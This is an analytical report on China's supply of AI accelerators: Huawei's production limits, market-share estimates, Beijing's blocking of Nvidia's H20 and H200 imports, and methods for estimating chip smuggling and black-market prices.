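Chip fabrication is one limit. US controls keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China, so SMIC, the country's leading chip manufacturer, fits about half as many transistors per square millimetre as TSMC does for Nvidia's newest chips. SMIC also loses more large dies to defects. Epoch AI thinks these losses are why Huawei shrank each processor die from about 665 square millimetres in the 910C to about 400 in the 950.

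High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the tighter limit for now. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before the United States restricted it in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects them to run out in 2026. China's main memory maker, CXMT, is only starting to produce HBM in quantity. Epoch AI therefore expects half of Huawei's 2026 output to be the 950PR, which probably uses slower, cheaper memory. Of the other chips, it expects 430,000 to be 910Cs and only 320,000 to be 950DTs.

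By those estimates, Huawei's entire 2026 output has nearly six times the arithmetic performance of the million H20s Nvidia shipped in 2024, but slightly less total memory bandwidth.

DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times. That is half of Epoch AI's estimate for the year, though the deliveries may continue into 2027. When Huawei raised the chip's price, it told customers that components were scarce.

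Smaller suppliers compete with Huawei for the same factories and memory. Tom's Hardware reported that Cambricon was aiming for 500,000 chips in 2026. The market research firm IDC put Cambricon's share at 5 per cent of the roughly 2 million accelerators shipped in China in the first half of the year, or about 100,000. To reach its target, Cambricon would have to ship about 400,000 in the second half.

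### Market shares

Estimates of market share differ widely, even for the same year. IDC's figures for 2025 come from Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* (2026) and those for the first half of 2026 from TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Another research firm, TrendForce, counts chips that internet companies design for themselves as a separate group (Deng, *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, 2026). The table includes that group among the Chinese chips. Huawei has published its own figures, which Phoenix reported.

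| Estimate | Period | Nvidia | Huawei | All Chinese chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IDC | 2025 | 55% | 20% | 41% |
| IDC | First half of 2026 | 34% | 28% | up to 66% |
| TrendForce | 2025 | 34% (all foreign) | – | 66% |
| TrendForce | 2026 forecast | 21% (all foreign) | – | 79% |
| Huawei | 2026 | 8% | 50% | – |

Both IDC's and TrendForce's figures show Nvidia's share of the Chinese market falling, but the size of that share depends on what each firm counts. IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia accelerators in the first half of 2026. Nvidia's licensed H200 sales up to July came to less than $0.9 billion, or at most about 36,000 chips, so nearly all the chips IDC counted must be something other than licensed H200s. They could include weaker cards that need no licence, chips from older stock, and smuggled chips. IDC did not specify which products it had counted, or whether they included Nvidia's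 most advanced chips, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34%* (2026). These figures are therefore unsuitable for measuring legal imports.

The number of accelerators shipped in China grew by about 5 per cent from the first half of 2025, based on the growth rates in Radar Digital's *Nvidia falls to 34% in China and Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Nvidia's shipments fell by about 530,000, but other suppliers' shipments rose by slightly more. The additional chips did not necessarily make up for the lost computing power.

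### Getting by with fewer chips

A developer can also redesign its model to need less computing. DeepSeek's V3 is the best-known example. According to the company's December 2024 technical report, it trained V3 on 2,048 H800s in about two months, using 2.79 million chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and trial runs.

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many specialised parts, so it uses just 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers. Because of the H800's slower interconnect, DeepSeek limited how many machines each token could reach and set aside part of every chip to manage communication.

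Chinese developers have since trained larger models in the same way. In 2026 the delivery company Meituan disclosed that it had trained LongCat 2.0 on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses about 48 billion of them for each token. Cunningham estimated that the training took 10²⁵ operations and about 33 days, probably on chips similar to Huawei's older 910B. Ten thousand H200s could do the same work in about a month, so Meituan needed roughly five Chinese chips to match one H200. Meituan says it never had to return to an earlier saved version and repeat part of the run, but nobody outside the company can verify this. LongCat is competent but performs below the leading models.

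DeepSeek optimised its V4 model, which it previewed in April 2026, for Huawei's Ascend chips. Reuters reported that Ascend chips did some of the training but did not establish which part. According to a leaked transcript, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that the company had about 16,000 Huawei chips. Cunningham concluded that these could handle DeepSeek's inference and much of the refinement after initial training, but that there is no proof they did the initial training.

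More efficient models don't necessarily reduce demand for chips. DeepSeek's models made AI cheaper to use, and Chinese companies responded by ordering more H20s. Developers everywhere also have reasons to save computing power, so an analyst should count only the savings that a restriction caused.

### Waiting

A buyer that expects a better chip soon, or that still has spare capacity, may do nothing. For example, *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, Wang and Delach's review of Chinese commentary on the H200, reports that the Chinese government approved 400,000 of the chips for Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance in early 2026, but that the companies did not immediately place orders. Caution about the H200 was only part of the reason, because US licensing terms were still unsettled.

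Some of the commentators argued that Washington could withdraw the H200 as suddenly as it had withdrawn the H20. Fear of a cutoff had also led companies to stockpile H20s a year earlier. A company adding to a system that already runs CUDA software gains from extra Nvidia chips, even if they are the last it can get, but a company planning a new system has a reason to avoid a supplier it may lose.

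A company with idle chips or stable demand loses little by waiting, but a developer racing to release a model loses months of computing that it cannot get back.

### Which buyers choose what

Large internet companies have the most options. They can afford to stockpile, and they have the engineers to adapt their software and enough chips to justify the work. Some design their own chips, as Alibaba does through T-Head and Baidu through Kunlunxin. They also run data centres abroad, where they can use chips they cannot import.

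Start-ups that develop leading models depend more on Nvidia because training is a larger part of their work. According to Cunningham, DeepSeek and Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, still appear to reserve Nvidia chips for their most important training runs. Few start-ups can pay for a year's supply in advance. They are more likely to make their models more efficient, rent chips, or move inference to Huawei.

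State-owned companies and local governments lose the least from restrictions on the H20. Many of the computing centres that local governments built in 2025 came with implicit instructions to buy Chinese chips, Khaleej Times reported, so these centres would have bought few H20s anyway.

Universities are probably the least able to adapt. They buy in small quantities, and much of the research code they use is written for Nvidia chips. They can use gaming and workstation cards, which are adequate for small experiments but not for training large models.

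### Estimating how much buyers can replace in a year

The loss of the H20 in April 2025 shows how to make the estimate:

1. Choose a baseline from before the stockpiling began. For the H20 this is about a million chips a year.
2. Convert the loss into arithmetic performance and memory bandwidth, and keep the two separate.
3. Subtract the stockpile. Sales of $4.6 billion in the last quarter come to between 307,000 and 383,000 chips, which is 57,000 to 133,000 more than usual.
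4. Add only the Chinese chips that factories made because of the restriction. A company that outbids another for an Ascend solves its own problem but adds nothing to the national total.
5. Add the efficiency gains that the restriction caused. A range of 0 to 10 per cent is a reasonable assumption for one year, because large developers already use efficient software.
6. Count waiting as zero, since it postpones work without replacing any chips.

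The fourth step is the most uncertain. According to IDC, Huawei shipped about 200,000 more chips in the second half of 2025 than in the first. If the restriction caused the entire increase and all the extra chips were 910Cs, they would have replaced 16 per cent of the H20's annual memory bandwidth and all of its arithmetic performance. If both figures are cut by a fifth to allow for Huawei's weaker software, they fall to 13 and 80 per cent. The true figures are probably close to zero, because Huawei has to order processors and memory months ahead.

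| Choice | Memory bandwidth replaced | Arithmetic performance replaced |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Buying early | 6–13% | 6–13% |
| Switching to Chinese chips | 0–13% | 0–80% |
| Using fewer chips | 0–10% | 0–10% |
| Waiting | 0% | 0% |

Memory bandwidth is the better measure for the H20, which companies used mainly for inference. By that measure, buyers could replace 6 to 36 per cent of a year's supply. They would have to do without the rest or look for smuggled or rented chips.

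## Allowing for the decisions of the buyers' own government

A BIS licence lets an American company ship a chip, but the chip still has to get through Chinese customs. Washington loosened its rules for the H20 in July 2025 and for the H200 that December, and both times Beijing kept most of the newly legal chips out of the mainland. An analyst who counts licences as deliveries will overstate how many chips China received, and may later blame a new US restriction for a shortage that Beijing had already caused.

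### Three limits on deliveries

For any one company, legal deliveries cannot exceed the smallest of three numbers:

deliveries ≤ min(L, A, D)

where L is the number of chips the United States has licensed, A is the number Beijing admits, and D is the number the company wants at the current price. The seller's willingness to ship is a further limit, which mattered little until Nvidia stopped shipping in November 2026.

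The calculation has to be done separately for each company, because national totals can hide a mismatch between who has a US licence and who has Chinese permission. Suppose one company has a US licence for 100,000 chips and Chinese permission for 10,000. Another has Chinese permission for 40,000 but no US licence. Each wants 50,000. Only 10,000 chips can arrive, because the first company is limited by its Chinese permission and the second has no licence. The national totals (100,000 licensed, 50,000 permitted by China and 100,000 wanted) would wrongly suggest 50,000.

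DeepSeek may have had this problem. Chinese officials told it in July 2026 that it could buy some H200s, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). About ten Chinese companies had US licences, but press reports usually name only Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

A US limit affects deliveries only when it is the smallest of the three numbers. If Washington cut the first company's licence from 100,000 chips to 50,000, deliveries to the mainland would stay at 10,000. But the three numbers influence each other. Beijing reacts to American decisions, and companies order less when they expect a refusal, so the formula is better for explaining a past quarter than for predicting the next one.

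### The H20 after July 2025

Nvidia expected strong sales when Washington promised new H20 licences. On 29 July 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had ordered 300,000 more H20s from TSMC. Two days later China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned the company over alleged back doors, which are hidden ways to access or control a chip remotely.

The regulator told Nvidia in a Chinese-language notice to explain the risk and submit evidence. The regulator cited calls in the US Congress for location tracking in exported chips, and unnamed American experts who said Nvidia could already track its chips and shut them down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors.

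Over the next three months, the press reported four more measures:

| Date of report | Measure | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 August 2025 | Officials advise companies against using the H20, especially for government work | Bloomberg |
| 17 September 2025 | The internet regulator tells companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D | Financial Times |
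| 10 October 2025 | Customs officers step up checks on Nvidia chips at major ports | Financial Times |
| 5 November 2025 | New data centres with state funding must use Chinese chips; those less than 30 per cent complete must remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them | Reuters |

Accounts of the September order differ because all four reports relied on unnamed sources and Beijing published no general ban. *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong*, from ITIF, a Washington think tank that supports the sales, describes the order as a ban on buying Nvidia products. The Financial Times report named only the RTX Pro 6000D, and the Atlantic Council wrote of a ban on the H20. Private instructions give Beijing the same flexibility that is-informed letters give BIS, since officials can tighten or relax them without changing a published rule.

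Licensed H20 sales totalled about $60 million by January 2026. At the chip's estimated price, that is 4,000 to 5,000 chips, compared with about a million in 2024. BIS had been issuing licences since August, so Beijing's opposition was probably the main limit on sales. Leftover stock from before the April ban also reduced demand. In November 2025 Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, blamed geopolitics and growing competition in China for the lack of large orders.

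### The H200 in 2026

Beijing was quick to block the H200. In the same week that BIS issued its January rule, Reuters reported that Chinese authorities had told customs agents the chip was not permitted to enter the country. Officials also told technology companies to buy it only when necessary. The main limit on deliveries then changed several times during the year:

| Period in 2026 | Washington | Beijing | Main limit |
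| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mid-January | Opens case-by-case review | Holds the chip at customs | Both governments |
| Late January and February | State Department seeks tighter terms | Approves 400,000 chips for three companies | US licensing |
| May to July | Has approved about ten companies | Has yet to allow significant imports | Beijing |
| August to October | Allows up to 100,000 chips per company | Admits about 10,000 each for several companies | Beijing |
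| From 17 November | Licences still available | Still withholds approval for large imports | Nvidia has stopped shipping |

The second row shows that a reported Chinese approval does not guarantee that chips will arrive. Wang and Delach noted that while those approvals went unused, Beijing was considering requiring buyers to purchase some Chinese chips with every H200 order. In May, Kress told investors that Nvidia was still "uncertain whether any imports will be allowed into the country".

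Under Secretary Kessler testified in July that exports to mainland China and Hong Kong had been minimal (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026). His testimony is the best evidence for the first half of the year, because BIS administers the licences.

By then Beijing had begun to relent. The Straits Times, citing The Information, reported on 9 July that companies could apply for H200s if they said how many they needed and why. The total might be less than 200,000 chips. Officials wanted companies to use them for training and to prefer Chinese processors for inference.

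The August deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent came under individual import licences, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Each company had US permission to buy up to 100,000 H200s, but most of that allowance had to stay outside the mainland. The Financial Times attributed this condition to Beijing, according to *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). Chinese regulators told the companies they could send the chips to Hong Kong.

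On 19 November, the House Foreign Affairs Committee released licensing records. Applicants had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). These figures include AMD's chips as well as Nvidia's, but the approvals were still more than four times the 200,000 chips that Beijing was reportedly considering.

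### The chips held in Hong Kong

US chip controls treat Hong Kong as part of China, but Hong Kong has its own customs border with the mainland. A chip shipped there uses up part of a US licence without entering China's domestic market, so US export figures can rise even if no chips reach mainland data centres.

In early November 2026, two unnamed people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At $25,000 to $35,000 each, 600,000 chips would cost $15 billion to $21 billion. Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales in the two quarters to October came to less than $3.3 billion, or at most about 132,000 chips at the lower price.

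Nvidia may not have recorded some shipments as sales, the stockpile may include chips that other companies own, or the count may be wrong. Kessler's testimony makes the count even harder to believe, because nearly all of the chips would have had to arrive in less than four months. The report is reasonable evidence that a stockpile exists but weak evidence of its size.

Many of the chips may be unusable where they are. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reported that Hong Kong could not power them. An H200 draws up to 700 watts, so 600,000 of them would need up to 420 megawatts, not counting cooling and the rest of the servers. Chinese companies could still use chips in other countries over a network, so an analyst should record a chip's location separately from its user.

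### The Chinese debate

Chinese commentators disagree about whether to buy the H200 for faster progress or refuse it for independence. Wang and Delach, student analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reviewed this debate in Chinese newspapers and policy commentary.

The case for buying starts from the claim that Chinese companies have engineers and plenty of uses for AI, but too few chips to train models quickly or run them for everyone who wants them. *Securities Times*, a state-owned financial newspaper, reported that chips such as the H100 and H200 still had the advantage in heavy training work. In July 2025 *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, published an interview acknowledging that the chip then available to China could not train models with a trillion parameters. Wang and Delach call that chip the H200, but they presumably mean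 the H20, because the United States still barred the H200 at the time.

The same *People's Daily* interview also warned that Nvidia used its CUDA software to lock in customers, and called for independence through Chinese designs, manufacturing and programming tools. In December *Economic Daily*, another state newspaper, argued that a temporary loosening of US rules could not restore trust, and said Chinese AI chips were already on official procurement lists. A *People's Daily* commentary in August had asked how China could trust Nvidia without convincing proof of security.

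These newspapers indicate what officials will allow people to argue, but are a poor guide to what companies want. In October 2026 ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had more than 3 million of Nvidia's new RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards on order, worth over $35 billion at list price, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). Some of that may be over-ordering by companies that expect to receive less, but orders this large suggest that the companies want Nvidia's products.

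Both sides want China to make its own chips eventually, but they disagree about whether buying from Nvidia in the meantime would delay this. AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026) reports that Chinese factories cannot keep up with demand, so imports displace few Chinese chips in the short run. Software is a stronger reason to expect a delay. If the best developers keep writing for CUDA, Huawei gets fewer bug reports and less practice with demanding customers, even if it sells every chip it makes.

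Beijing's reported instruction to use H200s for training and Chinese chips for inference is a compromise between the two positions. It reserves inference, a large and growing market, for Chinese manufacturers, but leaves leading developers dependent on CUDA for training, the work they would find hardest to move off it.

### Three explanations for Beijing's conduct

Beijing may block chips to protect Chinese chipmakers, to guard against surveillance or a sudden cut-off in supply, or to bargain with Washington. These motives can coexist, but they lead to different predictions about which chips it would block and when.

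If Beijing aims to help Chinese chipmakers, it should be strictest with Nvidia chips that Chinese products can replace, and more lenient when supplies run short. Most of the evidence fits this prediction. The Financial Times reported in March 2025 that Chinese energy-efficiency rules were discouraging purchases of the H20, weeks before Washington stopped its sale. The newspaper also reported that officials blocked the RTX Pro 6000D in September, after concluding that Chinese processors matched the Nvidia chips then permitted. Officials later allowed in some of the much stronger H200s when companies were short of computing power. Analysts quoted in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) said Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while keeping self-sufficiency as its goal.

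Fear of surveillance explains the summons of July 2025 and the advice against using H20s for government work, but it explains much less of what happened later. A back door would be as dangerous in an H200 as in an RTX Pro 6000D, yet Beijing let in thousands of H200s for the country's largest internet companies. There is no sign that it ordered those companies to switch off the H20s they already had. Keeping a chip in Hong Kong would not make a back door any less dangerous either.

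Beijing had reason to fear a sudden cut-off after April 2025. But if that were its most urgent concern, it would probably want companies to bring as many chips as possible into the mainland, where the United States could not easily prevent their use. Instead, it told companies to leave most of their H200s outside the mainland. In the long run, the remedy for a cut-off is a strong domestic industry, so fear of a cut-off and a desire to support Chinese chipmakers lead to nearly the same policy, and the dates don't show which motive was behind it.

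The bargaining explanation fits the dates less well. In July 2025, American officials presented the return of the H20 as part of a trade deal involving rare-earth magnets, and Beijing summoned Nvidia two weeks later. President Trump offered the H200 in December, and Chinese customs held it up in January. If Beijing had bargained for these chips, it would presumably have let Chinese companies buy them.

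Beijing may have been refusing one concession to get a better one. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese officials wanted Washington to ease its controls on high-bandwidth memory. Chinese chipmakers need that memory for their own products, so the request also fits the first explanation.

Trade bargaining seems to have influenced the antitrust case against Nvidia. Chinese regulators announced their preliminary finding on 15 September 2025, during trade talks in Madrid. After Trump and Xi Jinping met on 30 October, the White House said China would end its investigations of American chip companies. A few days later, Reuters reported the restrictions on state-funded data centres. Officials may have issued them before the meeting, but there was no sign that the truce had led Beijing to withdraw them.

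Support for Chinese chipmakers is therefore the best explanation for most of the restrictions, though shortages limit how far Beijing will go. ITIF also thinks Beijing is mainly protecting its chipmakers, and concludes that the United States should use trade talks to win access for Nvidia. In support, it argued in December 2025 that China had surplus computing capacity, but by July 2026 Chinese labs were short of it. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, likewise said that Beijing wants to push Nvidia out eventually but needs its chips for now, according to EconoTimes' *China Seeks to Push Out Nvidia but Still Needs U.S. AI Chips* (2026).

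If this explanation is right, US rules that reduce China's other sources of computing power should make Beijing more willing to admit Nvidia chips. The November 2026 restrictions reduced those sources by limiting remote access to chips abroad and making it harder for Chinese designers to use TSMC's advanced factories. If this prediction is right, Beijing's limit on the H200 will rise in 2027, and US licensing decisions will matter more than in 2026.

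### Signs of which way Beijing is leaning

Some signs are much more reliable than others. The most useful ones, roughly in order, are:

- **Deliveries to mainland data centres.** Shipments well above 10,000 chips per company, or the release of the Hong Kong stockpile, would show that Beijing had raised its limit. Nvidia's sales figures cannot show this alone, because they may include chips stuck in Hong Kong.
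- **Treatment of the RTX Pro 5500.** This card is weaker than the H200, so Chinese chips can replace it more easily. If customs officers admit it by the hundred thousand, Beijing has probably put the shortage ahead of its chipmakers.
- **Conditions on import licences.** A compulsory purchase of Chinese chips with each H200 would protect domestic suppliers while letting in more imports. Permission to use H200s for inference would be a larger concession.
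- **Rules for state-funded data centres.** Beijing has the most control over these buyers, and their tenders often specify which chips they will accept. An exception for Nvidia would be a strong sign of loosening.
- **Mainland prices.** An eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan at the end of October 2026, about three times the price a year earlier, one person told Reuters. A sharp fall would suggest that more chips were getting in, though smuggling or weaker demand could also cause it.
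- **Chinese production.** A shortage of memory or factory capacity makes imports more likely, and a large increase in Huawei's output makes them less likely.

A Chinese company that shifts spending to domestic suppliers may be responding to US rules rather than to pressure from Beijing. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027, and is now considering moving up to half of its budget for buying and renting Nvidia hardware to Chinese suppliers, AsiaOne reported. The company was responding to the US rule on remote access, which its president, Martin Lau, said "sets everyone back in China".

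Official statements are the weakest evidence of what the buyers' government will allow. In July 2026 the Chinese embassy in Washington objected to the "weaponisation" of technology and called for stable supply chains, while Chinese customs was still blocking nearly all the H200s that the United States had licensed.

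## Estimating smuggling and resale

When either government blocks a chip, some buyers look for it in the secondary market, outside the maker's authorised sales. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most thorough estimate of the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025, at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the hardware needed to match one H100 in 8-bit arithmetic. By that measure, an H20 counts as 0.15 and a B200, a leading Blackwell chip, as about 2.3.

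### What the market sells

The most valuable goods are data-centre chips that the United States has never allowed China to buy, including Nvidia's newest products. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* reports B300s in the network of a state-owned company. The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) describes a GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 linked Blackwell chips, installed at a Chinese data centre.

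Other chips entered China legally and were resold after an export cut-off, such as A100s delivered before the autumn of 2022 and H20s delivered before April 2025. Smuggling estimates should exclude these chips, because their resale moves computing power between Chinese owners without adding to China's total.

Gaming cards are a cheaper option. The RTX 4090 and 5090 both exceed the TPP limit of 4,800 for products not meant for data centres, so they need a licence too. Smugglers ship them alongside data-centre chips. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) describes an October 2026 indictment that covers more than $300 million of servers containing A100s, H100s and both gaming cards.

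Chinese workshops also rebuild gaming cards for AI. A common conversion doubles an RTX 4090's memory from 24 GB to 48 GB. The card can then hold a larger model, but its memory bandwidth stays the same, at about a quarter of the H20's. GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) describes independent repair shops that salvage parts from the dead circuit boards of banned cards. Such repairs extend the life of smuggled chips, which Nvidia does not service.

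Old mining cards are the least important of these goods, but they show how a buyer can undo a downgrade. In 2021, Nvidia sold the CMP 170HX for about $4,000 to $5,000 to people mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. The card has the same basic design as the A100 and reads its memory at 1,493 GB/s, but it is very slow at the fused multiply-add, a single instruction that multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Ethereum stopped using miners in 2022, so the cards were no longer needed to mine it.

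Xing (2025), in *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications*, tested a workaround from open-source programmers that makes the mining card multiply and add in two separate steps. The workaround increased the card's speed on 32-bit numbers more than 15-fold and more than tripled the speed of language-model inference in some number formats.

The card still has only 8 GB of memory, too little for most useful models. Xing roughly estimates that 12,000 to 37,000 cards were sold worldwide, though the estimates cover only one year and are probably low. Even 37,000 cards would have less total memory bandwidth than 14,000 H20s.

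### How the chips reach China

Smugglers use two main routes, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In one, shell companies in third countries buy modest quantities of chips from resellers and re-export them. In the other, a cloud company in a third country buys large quantities directly from server makers or Nvidia and re-exports some of them.

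Selling these chips inside China is not illegal, so traders can advertise them openly. "It's like a seafood market," one distributor told the Financial Times for its 2025 investigation, *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*. Outsiders can observe prices only because the chips are traded openly.

### What the price measures

The premium is the amount by which the Chinese price exceeds the US price:

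premium = (Chinese price − US price) ÷ US price

On 10 October 2026 a server with eight B300s cost more than 17 million yuan in Shenzhen, according to the Chinese business magazine Caijing's *倒卖B300* ("Reselling B300s"). At the article's exchange rate of 6.7 yuan to the dollar, that is about $2.54 million, or about 360 per cent more than the US factory price of about $550,000.

The premium has to cover the smugglers' costs, their risk of losing the goods or going to prison, and a margin for each middleman. The rest comes from buyers outbidding each other for scarce chips. A rising premium can therefore mean that enforcement has improved or that demand has grown. Enforcement is the likelier cause if fewer chips arrive as the premium rises, and demand is likelier if more arrive.

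| Date | Eight-chip server | Price in China | Nearest rule change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | H100 | $380,000–410,000 | After the October 2023 limits |
| Mid-May 2025 | B200 | over 4 million yuan ($550,000) | A month after the US stopped H20 sales |
| July 2025 | B200 | 3–3.5 million yuan ($420,000–490,000) | As the US allowed the H20 again |
| October 2025 | H200 | about 2 million yuan ($280,000) | Before the US allowed the H200 |
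| April 2026 | B300 | 5.5–7 million yuan ($0.8–1.0 million) | Three months after the H200 rule |
| September 2026 | B300 | over 15 million yuan ($2.2 million) | Eight months after the H200 rule |
| End of October 2026 | H200 | over 6 million yuan ($0.9 million) | Before the remote-access rule |
| Late November 2026 | B300 | $3.0–3.4 million | Days after the remote-access rule |

The 2024 prices come from three orders in Epoch AI's records, the 2025 B200 prices from the Financial Times, and the B300 prices up to September from Caijing. The H200 prices come from one person who spoke to Reuters. The last row is a Washington Post finding, as reported by Shalev (2026) in *Banned Nvidia Chips Are Still on Sale in Shenzhen*.

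The B300's premium rose from between 50 and 90 per cent in April 2026 to about 360 per cent in October. The chip was banned throughout, so a change in its own legal status can't explain the rise. One likely cause is a shortage of smuggled chips. James reported in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (2026) that the price of five-year-old A100 servers tripled to as much as $82,000 in June, after a crackdown on smuggling and a customs freeze. Buyers also turned to gaming cards. Demand was growing at the same time, and we can't tell from these prices how much each factor contributed.

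The November price is even harder to attribute to one rule. Stan reported in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (2026) that thousands of B300s came up for resale after the remote-access rule. That supply should have pushed the price down. Rents for B300s in Asian data centres did fall, according to Stan's *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* (2026). The rule may have made chips abroad less useful to Chinese companies and chips inside China more valuable, but Shenzhen prices had already been climbing for months.

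Premiums also depend on which US price an analyst chooses. Epoch AI's figures for two of the 2024 orders imply that buyers paid $383,000 and $412,000 per eight chips, a difference of 7 per cent. The premiums are 28 and 106 per cent because the maker's price is assumed to be $300,000 for the first order and $200,000 for the second. The $200,000 price may cover the chips but not the rest of the server.

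A quoted price also doesn't show that a sale took place. Caijing followed a broker who spent two months looking for B300s and never completed a deal. One night in Shenzhen he waited with forty or fifty other people outside a hotel where an owner was supposedly staying, but everyone he asked was another middleman. When he did find a server, the seller required the buyer to order eight more for later delivery. With so many middlemen, many brokers can advertise the same server, which makes supply look larger than it is.

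### Four ways to estimate quantities

Epoch AI added up twelve known cases from indictments and news reports, involving about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two of the cases account for 89 per cent of the computing power. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, but explicitly say only that $510 million worth reached China. The other involves Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation.

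To get from known cases to a total, Epoch AI in effect calculates

total = alleged chips × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

If half of the 282,000 arrived and investigators and journalists detect 25 per cent of smuggling, the total is 564,000. It falls to 176,000 if they detect 80 per cent and rises to 1.4 million if they detect 10 per cent. Epoch AI's full simulation gives 530,000, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Varying the detection rate alone produces nearly the same range, so most of the uncertainty comes from that rate, which nobody has measured for chips. Epoch AI chose a median of about 25 per cent partly because investigators detect tax evasion and corporate fraud at similar rates.

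Using one detection rate for every case is a weakness, because a $2.5 billion scheme is probably easier to notice than a $2 million one. If so, multiplying the large cases by four overstates the total.

One way to estimate the number of smuggled chips is to multiply the number of vendors by the number of chips each one sells. Wall Street Journal reporters found more than 70 distributors in 2024 and spoke to 25 of them. The New York Times found a similar number of shops. Epoch AI assumed that there were between 38 and 150 vendors in 2024, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. Taking values near the geometric mean of each range, 75 vendors selling 1,600 chips each would sell 120,000 chips a year. Epoch AI also added chips that buyers obtained without a vendor, which it estimated at about a fifth of the total.

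CNAS also counted 132 advertisements on three Chinese marketplaces. The sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS calls these data unreliable, and Caijing's account of the brokers supports that judgment.

**Comparing trade records.** Malaysia imported $6.45 billion of GPUs in the first four months of 2025, more than the $4.9 billion it imported in all of 2024, according to TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025). This alone is weak evidence of smuggling, because companies were also building large data centres there.

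A better method compares the exporting and importing countries' records of the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smugglers have a reason to hide the destination when goods leave Malaysia, but less reason to hide the origin when they arrive in China. At $300,000 to $550,000 per eight-chip server, the missing $3.2 billion would represent 47,000 to 85,000 chips. Some of the gap may have innocent causes, such as servers without restricted chips or goods that passed through a free-trade zone.

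Counts based on records that name the chips are far lower. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found 50 suspicious shipments between 2023 and 2025, worth a total of $13.4 million, or less than half a per cent of the Malaysian gap. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume because it counted only chips named in the documents.

**Checking deliveries against installed chips.** Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at the company's sites. The missing 50,000 could be in China, in storage or in places that Nvidia did not check, so Epoch AI allows that none of them may have been smuggled. This method works for a single company whose records are available, but not for China as a whole, because public lists of AI supercomputers are too incomplete. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al.,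 2025) covers 500 systems, which make up only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity.

### Comparing the estimates

| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90% range | Method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000–800,000 | Simulation of the two routes |
| Financial Times | About April to July 2025 | Over $1 billion | None given | Sales contracts and people involved |
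| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000–1.3 million | CNAS's 2024 figure projected forward |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents (466,000 chips) | 290,000–1.6 million | Known cases combined with seller estimates |
| Epoch AI | 2024–2025, Malaysia only | $3.2 billion | None given | Gap between two countries' trade records |

The Financial Times figure covers only the sales that reporters could document. Epoch AI converts it to about 24,000 chips, a third of the quarterly average in its own estimate for 2025. The two figures are compatible if reporters found a third of the sales.

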